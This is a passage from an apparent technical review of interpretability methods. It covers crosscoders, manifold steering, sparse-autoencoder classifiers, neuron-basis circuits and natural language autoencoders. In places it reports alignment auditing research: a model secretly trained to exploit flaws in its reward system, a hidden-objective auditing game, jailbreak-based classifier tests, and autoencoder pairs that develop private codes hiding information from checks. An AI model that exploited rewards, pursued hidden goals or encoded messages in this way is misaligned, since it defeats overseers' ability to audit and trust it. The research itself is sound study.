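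The second error, latent decoupling, has no counterpart in an SAE trained on one model. Suppose both models represent a concept at strength 1. The penalty is 2λ whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent with an atom of length 1 for each model, or two latents that each have an atom of length 1 for only one model. Minimizing the penalty therefore doesn't favor one shared concept over two model-specific ones, or the reverse.

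To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculate the scaling factor that makes a latent's contribution to the chat model best fit the base model's activations. They divide this factor by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests a real difference between the models, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the latent is equally present in both. They separate the two causes by repeating the test on the crosscoder's reconstructions and reconstruction errors. A concept lost to shrinkage should be in the base model's error, while a decoupled concept should be in its reconstruction, where other latents represent it.

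In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, and most of them failed these tests. A BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer apparent chat-only latents but more real ones, and showed almost no sign of either error. It has no penalty that pushes weak atoms towards zero, and because it limits how many latents can be active, it favours one shared latent over two separate ones. Its chat-only latents included some for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse a request.

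The scaling test checks for the concept along its direction in the chat model. If the base model represents the same concept in a different direction, the ratio could be near zero even though the concept is not new. A latent that passes is therefore better evidence of a new direction than of a new concept.

### Families related by symmetry

Crosscoders can also compare the activations of one layer on different versions of the same input. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) applies this to InceptionV1, the image model whose neurons respond to curves at different angles. Gorton rotated each image to 16 angles and added mirror images, making 32 versions. The crosscoder computed its latent values from only the original image and was trained to predict the activations for all 32 versions. Each latent therefore has 32 atoms, which describe how the layer's response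 changes as the image turns.

If one latent detects a curve facing up and another detects the same curve facing right, their lists of atoms should match once one list is shifted by a quarter turn. Gorton compared every pair of latents under all 32 rotations and reflections and kept each pair's highest cosine similarity. A map based on these similarities grouped the latents into families that largely agreed with those researchers had found by hand, such as one for corners and small indentations.

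A latent's atoms also show its symmetry. A curve detector's atoms repeat only after a full turn, but a line detector's repeat after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down. An ordinary SAE gives each orientation its own latent and leaves the relationship between them implicit. A group crosscoder also has separate latents for different orientations, but it provides a way to recognise that they belong together.

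Gorton reports that an ordinary SAE separated the families less clearly. The comparison was made by eye from two maps, and the SAE's map used plain cosine similarity, without trying the rotations and reflections. Some of the clearer grouping may therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the crosscoder. The method also requires researchers to know the symmetry in advance and be able to apply it to the input. Rotating an image is easy, but few concepts in text have such a simple transformation.

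## Effects on steering, detection and discovery

Blended or fragmented latents might still be good enough for practical work. Researchers use latents to steer a model (change its output by editing its activations), detect a known concept in a text, and discover concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### Steering around a circle

Adding one atom can push an activation off the circle of weekdays, even if the dictionary has an atom for each day. Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Someone who wants to change Monday to Thursday might add the Thursday atom to Monday's activation:

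Monday + 1 × Thursday = (0.10, 0.43)

Monday + 3 × Thursday = (−1.70, 1.30)

The first point is less than half as far from the centre as a real day, and its direction is midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The second is within 12 degrees of Thursday's direction but more than twice as far from the centre as a real day. Adding more of the Thursday atom never lands the point exactly on Thursday, because the Monday part remains. Switching off the Monday latent as well would solve the problem in this example. Under dilution the fix is harder, because several overlapping latents would have to change by the right amounts.

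Moving in a straight line from one day to another also leaves the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where the activation carries little information about the day.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the first curve, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve.

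They also ran the experiment in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, and checked whether these activations traced the activation curve. In the table, lower deviation is better, and an R² of 1 is a perfect match with the activation curve:

| Concept | Output deviation, straight path | Output deviation, curved path | R², straight path | R², path found from outputs |
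|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On the curved path, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

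Part of the curved path's advantage comes from the experiment's design, since the path passes through the averages for the days in between, and the outputs for those days define the output curve. Seven perpendicular directions, one per day, would also produce the jump, because a mixture of Monday and Thursday would have no Tuesday component. The reverse experiment is better evidence for the curve because its search optimized only for matching the outputs. But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where we would expect activations and outputs to be arranged similarly anyway.

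The method also worked on a surface. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words, from which it learned the layout. Moving along one direction of the fitted surface changed the predicted row but not the column, while straight paths again made the predictions jump. In a small video model of a car in a valley, straight paths blurred the car, while curved paths moved it smoothly up the hill.

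*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that steering along the curve of activations brought a model's predictions much closer to a distribution with a chosen mean than steering along a straight line did. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided activations into clusters and found that the best steering direction for each cluster differed substantially from the best single direction for all of them. Curvature would cause this, but so could differences in the other concepts the clusters represent. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labelled averages and a known shape such as a circle. Its method reliably reached the target answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

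These results matter most for steering partway along a path, for example to make a predicted age slightly higher. Wurgaft and colleagues' two paths start and end at the same averages, so the straight one is no worse if the only goal is a final answer of Thursday. Their straight path also differs from SAE steering, which adds an atom instead of joining two averages.

### Steering with latents and with simpler methods

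*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concept descriptions came from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model scored how well each answer incorporated the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a low score on any of these sharply lowered the total.

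Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the result to the model's activations.

Difference-in-means and SAE steering both add one fixed direction, so a curved concept is a problem for both, and curvature alone can't explain why the SAE did worse. Tiling might contribute, because a single latent may cover only part of a concept, whereas difference-in-means uses all the examples. The labels may also have been wrong or the latents badly chosen.

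In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that steering results depend heavily on how latents are labelled and selected. They labelled Gemma Scope latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, a latent received the tag "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They removed rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent.

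On several forums, these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, had scored in *AxBench*. They scored below prompting overall but were almost as good at introducing the concept. Latents that the method selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so better label wording doesn't fully explain the improvement.

The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a good latent, while the LoRA score came from *AxBench*'s own concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that these concepts were easier. Even so, the improvement came without any change to the dictionaries, which means that much of the original gap was not due to curvature or non-identifiability. Prompting has a separate advantage because developers train these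 models to follow instructions.

A latent that detects a concept well can also be a poor choice for steering. Steering requires the feature's own direction, as stefanhex points out on LessWrong, and that direction can differ from the feature's best probe even when no manifold is curved.

### Detecting known concepts

If latents match a model's concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should need less data and be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared it with logistic regression on the original activations and four other standard classifiers.

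They tested whether SAEs help a practitioner who already has the standard methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data in Gemma-2-9B, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAEs also gave no overall advantage with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes or with incorrect training labels.

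Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. That work used each latent's highest value over the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also used the whole text, SAE classifiers beat the standard methods on 19.6% of 60 tasks instead of 2.2%. But this fell to 8.7% once the standard methods included a classifier that also used the whole text.

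SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, because the latent did not activate on the French phrase. The model may have a separate feature for the English phrase, the SAE may have split a general concept by language, or the SAE's training text may have contained too little French.

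In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar weakness when they trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the classifiers on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 even on the new data. A classifier using the best single latent couldn't fit the training data well. One using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new data.

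The team identified two causes that don't depend on curves or on the lack of a unique dictionary:

- The SAE's reconstruction leaves out relevant information. A probe trained on reconstructions instead of activations lost only 0.002 on familiar test data but 0.048 on the new data.
- The original SAEs had not seen the model's own chat responses. Further training on chats closed about half the gap between SAE classifiers and the probe.

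Smith and colleagues could not determine what caused the rest. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly. Absorption or tiling would fit the second explanation, because a few latents would then miss part of the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers improved as they used more latents, which fits either explanation. Neither study tested whether SAEs did worst on concepts that lie on curves.

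Non-identifiability is a less likely cause, because two training runs could learn different latents that detect a concept equally well. Detection also became only slightly worse when Korznikov and colleagues fixed the atoms at random directions.

DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test was weak evidence about SAEs. Marks thinks even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe on new data, because classifiers that use only a few concepts don't necessarily generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable but such a large one implies the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

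Improving SAEs by the usual measures might not help much on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE from 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones were not significantly better at detection. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on these tasks.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of these failures occur in tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as steering and detection. Other methods can then work from examples or a prompt. SAEs are more useful when the goal is to find the concept, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" An SAE supplies a long list of specific candidates, and the researcher selects those that fit the data.

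Flawed latents can still be useful for this purpose, because once researchers have taken a concept from a latent, they can label the data for that concept directly and test the idea without the SAE. For example, a latent that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector, but researchers can still use it to form the hypothesis that protests matter.

Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a 2025 study that used an SAE to generate hypotheses about headline engagement. The researchers trained the SAE on text embeddings, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. A related study of the human preference data used to train chatbots found that people often preferred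 toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

In another example, researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found that latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model chooses the rhyme in advance, and experiments that changed its activations confirmed it. These latents came from a cross-layer transcoder rather than an SAE.

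Latents have also exposed errors in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. To find out which was right, they had three language models judge 1,000 sentences. The majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. (Human judges in an earlier check had disagreed with 13%, so the models may have been too strict.)

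The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on sentences where the models' outputs contradicted the CoLA label. Overall, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have been less accurate on the other sentences. The researchers first discovered the labelling errors using SAEs, but the discovery did not require them, because logistic regression also flagged many of the wrongly labelled sentences once the researchers checked where its predictions differed from the labels.

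Smith and colleagues similarly found that one of the latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training their final classifiers, so the linear probe that later outperformed the SAE had benefited from the SAE's finding. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

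Simpler methods have also caught up with SAEs in audits. In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams searched for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. SAEs helped find it, but Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning later turned out to be a good alternative, though only for auditors who have that data.

Marks thinks latents may be more valuable for removing a known problem when nobody has suitable labelled data. In one study, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed this influence by switching off latents they judged to be about gender, without using any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words also worked well, though a subtler concept might not have a list of words to delete.

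The limits of sparse dictionaries still affect discovery, mainly by causing searches to miss hypotheses. Because dictionaries differ between training runs, a second run may suggest hypotheses that the first did not. If a trait depends on temperature, a tiled dictionary may split the effect among so many latents that none stands out. Independent tests can expose a false hypothesis but cannot recover one that the SAE never suggested. An audit that finds no latent for deception is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent deception.

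## Methods that repair or replace the dictionary

SAEs are built on the assumptions that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, usually with non-negative coefficients, and that a simple encoder can recover those coefficients. The mildest repairs allow negative coefficients, restrict the directions or use a more powerful encoder. Other methods give up one-dimensional units, learned dictionaries or sums of directions.

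### Signed codes and a stronger encoder

The identifiable SAE, from Nelson and colleagues, makes three changes to a TopK SAE, each meant to remove an obstacle to agreement between training runs:

- It keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, so latents can be negative. A direction and its opposite then need only one atom.
- It penalises overlap between atoms that compete to describe the same input, which brings the dictionary closer to the approximate isometry condition in the near-identifiability theorem.
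- It runs the encoder five times, with z ← σ(Sz + W(x − b)). The learned matrix S lets active latents correct false readings in the others.

Signed codes can also capture a circle with two atoms. With Monday at (1, 0), Wednesday is −0.22 × east + 0.97 × north, which an ordinary SAE can't express without a west atom. But the two atoms can rotate freely in the plane, so the dictionary is still not unique.

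Nelson and colleagues tested the changes on Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2. "Atoms" is the average cosine between matched atoms in two runs, and "codes" is the overlap between their active sets:

| Version | Pythia error | Pythia atoms | Pythia codes | DINOv2 error | DINOv2 atoms | DINOv2 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Signed codes | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
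| Signed codes and overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| All three changes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

On real activations, no version of the method achieved both the lower reconstruction error and the improved stability claimed in the paper's abstract. Signed codes improved stability but slightly raised the error. The full version had the lowest error but also the least agreement.

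The full version did work on synthetic data. When the true atoms were clustered, and so harder to tell apart, it raised the overlap between active sets from 0.15 to 0.87. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the worse results on real activations may be due to optimisation problems and to SAEs that are too small. A third possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

The changes made little difference on practical tests. Classifiers built on a few latents had accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four versions. When latents were switched off to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, plain TopK did best, scoring 0.38 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK because zero clearly means "absent" when latents can't be negative.

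### Restricting the atoms or their order

Another way to gain stability is to restrict the atoms a dictionary can contain. Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and others introduced for vision models in 2025, require each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, so that it lies in the convex hull of the data. Nelson and colleagues report that this made the atoms more similar between runs.

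The constraint can't remove every ambiguity. If the data fill a circle, four atoms on that circle satisfy the constraint at any rotation. The constraint can also exclude a true atom. Suppose the activation for "ant" is a₁ ("starts with a") and the activation for "apple" is a₁ + a₂. If the activations are not mean-centered, no weighted average of them gives a₂ alone, because both include a₁. The dictionary can then contain the absorbed atom a₁ + a₂ but not the true atom a₂.

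Ordered SAEs, from Wang and colleagues, extend the Matryoshka idea by replacing its few nested groups with the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on. Training samples these groups at random, and the SAE has to reconstruct the activations from each sampled group alone. This should put the most useful latents first and give every run the same order.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best ordered SAE recovers the true dictionary, sorted by frequency, if the dictionary meets the spark condition. The proof depends on a lemma that any code that minimises the average loss over all cutoffs also minimises the loss with every latent available. The lemma fails when atoms overlap. For example, suppose the invented "mardi" activation is 3 × French + 2 × day, and the two atoms have an inner product of 0.48. If French comes first, raising its coefficient from 3 to 3 + ε lowers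 the squared error at the first cutoff by about 1.92ε, while the error with both latents rises by only ε². The true code therefore doesn't minimise the average loss. The same effect makes Matryoshka SAEs blend features through hedging.

Ordering may still help in practice. On synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true atoms, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE. But the ordinary SAE's error was more than three times as high, even though its objective was less restrictive, so poor training may explain part of the gap. In a second synthetic test, agreement between runs was about the same for both.

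On Gemma-2-2b, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents gave a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs but a lower average cosine similarity between runs. Their advantage held only up to a point between latents 1,024 and 2,048. Ordering therefore seems to concentrate stability in the most important latents, which could suit someone who plans to study only those.

### Grouping latents after training

If an SAE has spread a curve over many latents, researchers can try to group those latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering atoms that point in similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that this approach can miss groups. Two atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and atoms for distant parts of a curve can point in almost opposite directions, as those for Monday and Thursday do on the weekday circle (cosine −0.90).

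The paper groups latents by when they are active instead. Let sᵢ be 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. The researchers fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after controlling for all the others. If latents A and C are active together only because each tends to be active with B, they are correlated, but their coupling should be close to zero.

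The signs of the couplings also depend on how the SAE represents the manifold. Couplings within the group should be mostly positive under capture, strongly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. A method that looks only for latents that fire together would miss a shattered manifold.

The researchers compared measures of similarity on the three best latents for each of three concepts in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while atom directions and the correlation of latent values did not. However, a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising couplings. The test, which used only nine latents, supports using activity instead of direction but doesn't show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity.

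The researchers then searched a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents without specifying any concepts. They recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

They call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many latents respond to several unrelated things, which obscures the pattern. Rarity is probably another difficulty, since it takes a lot of text to distinguish latents that exclude each other from latents that are merely rare. With 64 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on about one token in 500, so two unrelated latents would be active together on only about four tokens in a million. Latents can also exclude each other without lying on a common curve, as those for French grammar and Python indentation do.

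### Building geometry into the method

A method can also use units with several dimensions from the start, rather than assembling groups afterwards. In a block model, each unit is a small group of atoms that switch on and off together. A weekday unit could contain the atoms east and north, with two signed amounts giving the position in the plane. Rotating both atoms changes the amounts but not the plane, so researchers can compare training runs by their planes and ignore the arbitrary choice of axes. In the synthetic test by Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, group-based methods recovered curved features far better than single SAE latents did.

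Block models still require a choice of block size. A two-dimensional block could hold a circle, but it could also hold two correlated one-dimensional features, blending them in a new way. Knowing the plane also doesn't show that the activations form a circle within it. Local models such as SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point, describe regions directly but need many regions to cover a curve.

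Matching-pursuit SAEs, introduced by Valérie Costa and others in 2025, change what a latent can detect. The encoder subtracts each chosen atom's contribution before choosing the next, so it can find a child feature after removing its parent. The decoder still adds up fixed directions, though, and an "apple" atom that has absorbed its parent feature would still explain "apple" in one step instead of two.

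Bilinear autoencoders, from Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis, use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation. If a and b are the coordinates in the weekday plane, a² + b² equals 1 for every day and 0 at the centre. One latent could therefore detect that an activation is on the circle, which no single direction can do, but other latents would have to identify the day. A quadratic function without linear terms gives opposite points on the circle the same value, and a single quadratic function can't describe a more complicated curve such as a helix.

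### Returning to neurons

Using a model's own neurons as the dictionary avoids the problem of choosing between dictionaries. The output of an MLP block is already a sum in which each neuron contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed vector from the model's weights. No separate dictionary has to be trained, so the result doesn't vary with the random seed used for training one. The usual objections are that too many neurons are active at once and that each one mixes unrelated concepts.

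Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned the first objection in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. They also set the units inside the circuit to their average values to see whether the preference disappeared.

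About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the coordinates of the block's output, which have no special axes, instead of true neurons. Circuits of true neurons, taken before the output weights mix them, were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference in size between neuron and SAE circuits.

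The four sets of test sentences were simple and followed fixed templates. Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning. In a second task, though, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and which later components use its output, then grouped each neuron's strong activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

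They then had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Using only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles the neuron's usual subject. Simulating a neuron's activity from its description was harder. For strong activations, the simulations undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond familiar examples.

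The sparsity claim is weaker than it first appears. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out an additional expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model therefore needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with the tens or hundreds of active latents in a typical SAE or transcoder. The comparison is not entirely fair, because replacing activations with such sparse reconstructions usually raises loss by more than 2.9%.

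### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged the idea that superposition makes neurons hard to interpret. Cammarata had helped discover one of the standard examples of superposition, an image-model circuit that seemed to store a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. On re-examining the circuit, Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

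Cammarata also studied the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons had seemed interpretable. Newer architectural improvements made 99% to 100% of these neurons easy to interpret, with no change to the model's size or training data. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular types, but did not start combining unrelated concepts. If lack of space had caused neurons to combine unrelated concepts, we would expect this to happen more in smaller models.

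For language models, Cammarata proposes that most apparent mixing is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron repeatedly extends what it detects to related cases. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the final examples might think they were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. A loose enough definition of "related" could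 make almost any neuron seem to have a single job.

The result is also compatible with superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, their output directions would have to overlap. Such neurons would be evidence that the model does not represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron, but not that it keeps concepts separate in the residual stream, where researchers train most SAEs.

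Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

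In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in practice. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness SAE latents share.

However, an older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that principal components gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons in AlexNet, an early image model. This may not apply to newer architectures if Cammarata is right that architectural flaws caused much of the difficulty of interpreting neurons.

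A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text could still fail on unusual inputs. This matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Using neurons also does not solve the problem of curves, since models often spread a continuous quantity such as line position over several neurons. Finally, neurons cover only the MLP blocks, so researchers need other units to describe what attention heads write.

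### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the sparse code with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them on Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes up to about 500 tokens about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, has to turn this text back into the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error:

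loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R is the reconstructor. The method does not assume that activations are sums, that few features are active or that features are directions.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the original passages. After this stage, the NLA explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

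NLAs helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Their descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model represented the user as probably a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

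They also gave an AI auditor a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With an NLA, the auditor could discover this without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The comparison favors the NLA because its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained the hidden knowledge. An auditor would have the same advantage with a real model, but the result is weaker evidence of what the activation itself contains.

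NLAs require a lot of compute. Further training for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and generating hundreds of tokens about each activation makes it impractical to monitor every token. NLAs also don't show how a model combines its representations or how these are arranged in space, so they can't be used to answer questions about circles and helices.

### Whether the descriptions are faithful

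Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does, so good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. SAEs have a similar weakness, since their loss can reward a blended atom that reconstructs well, but a false sentence is more persuasive than an unlabelled direction.

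Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often invent details. For a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found instead that unsupported details increased as training made the descriptions more useful. They studied different models (Qwen, Gemma and Apertus), which may explain the disagreement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, learns what range of activations fits a description and rewards the verbalizer when the real activation is likely within that range. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the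 growth of unsupported details.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether reconstruction depends on individual claims. Dingeto took descriptions from a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably harmed the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test also usually failed to detect a topic that the activation was known to contain. Most of the details that had no noticeable effect seemed to be absent from the activation, so the verbalizer had presumably filled them in around the right general subject.

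Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on synthetic stories, where the correct facts were known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which false statements conveyed real information. A separately trained reconstructor could not use these statements, which exposed the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. This test would catch codes that depend on exact wording, but it could miss the kind Dingeto found, because a false claim keeps its meaning when translated.

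Dingeto's remedy is to train the language model itself so that simple linear predictors can recover chosen facts from its activations. Researchers can then check an NLA's descriptions of those facts against an independent probe. In Pythia-160M, new verbalizers described the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with nearly 0% for the control model. Developers must also choose the facts in advance, so the method can't help with concepts nobody has thought of.

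Other tests suggest that the descriptions do reflect more than the visible text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The verbalizers could not have copied the word from the text, though they might have inferred it from hints also present in the activation.

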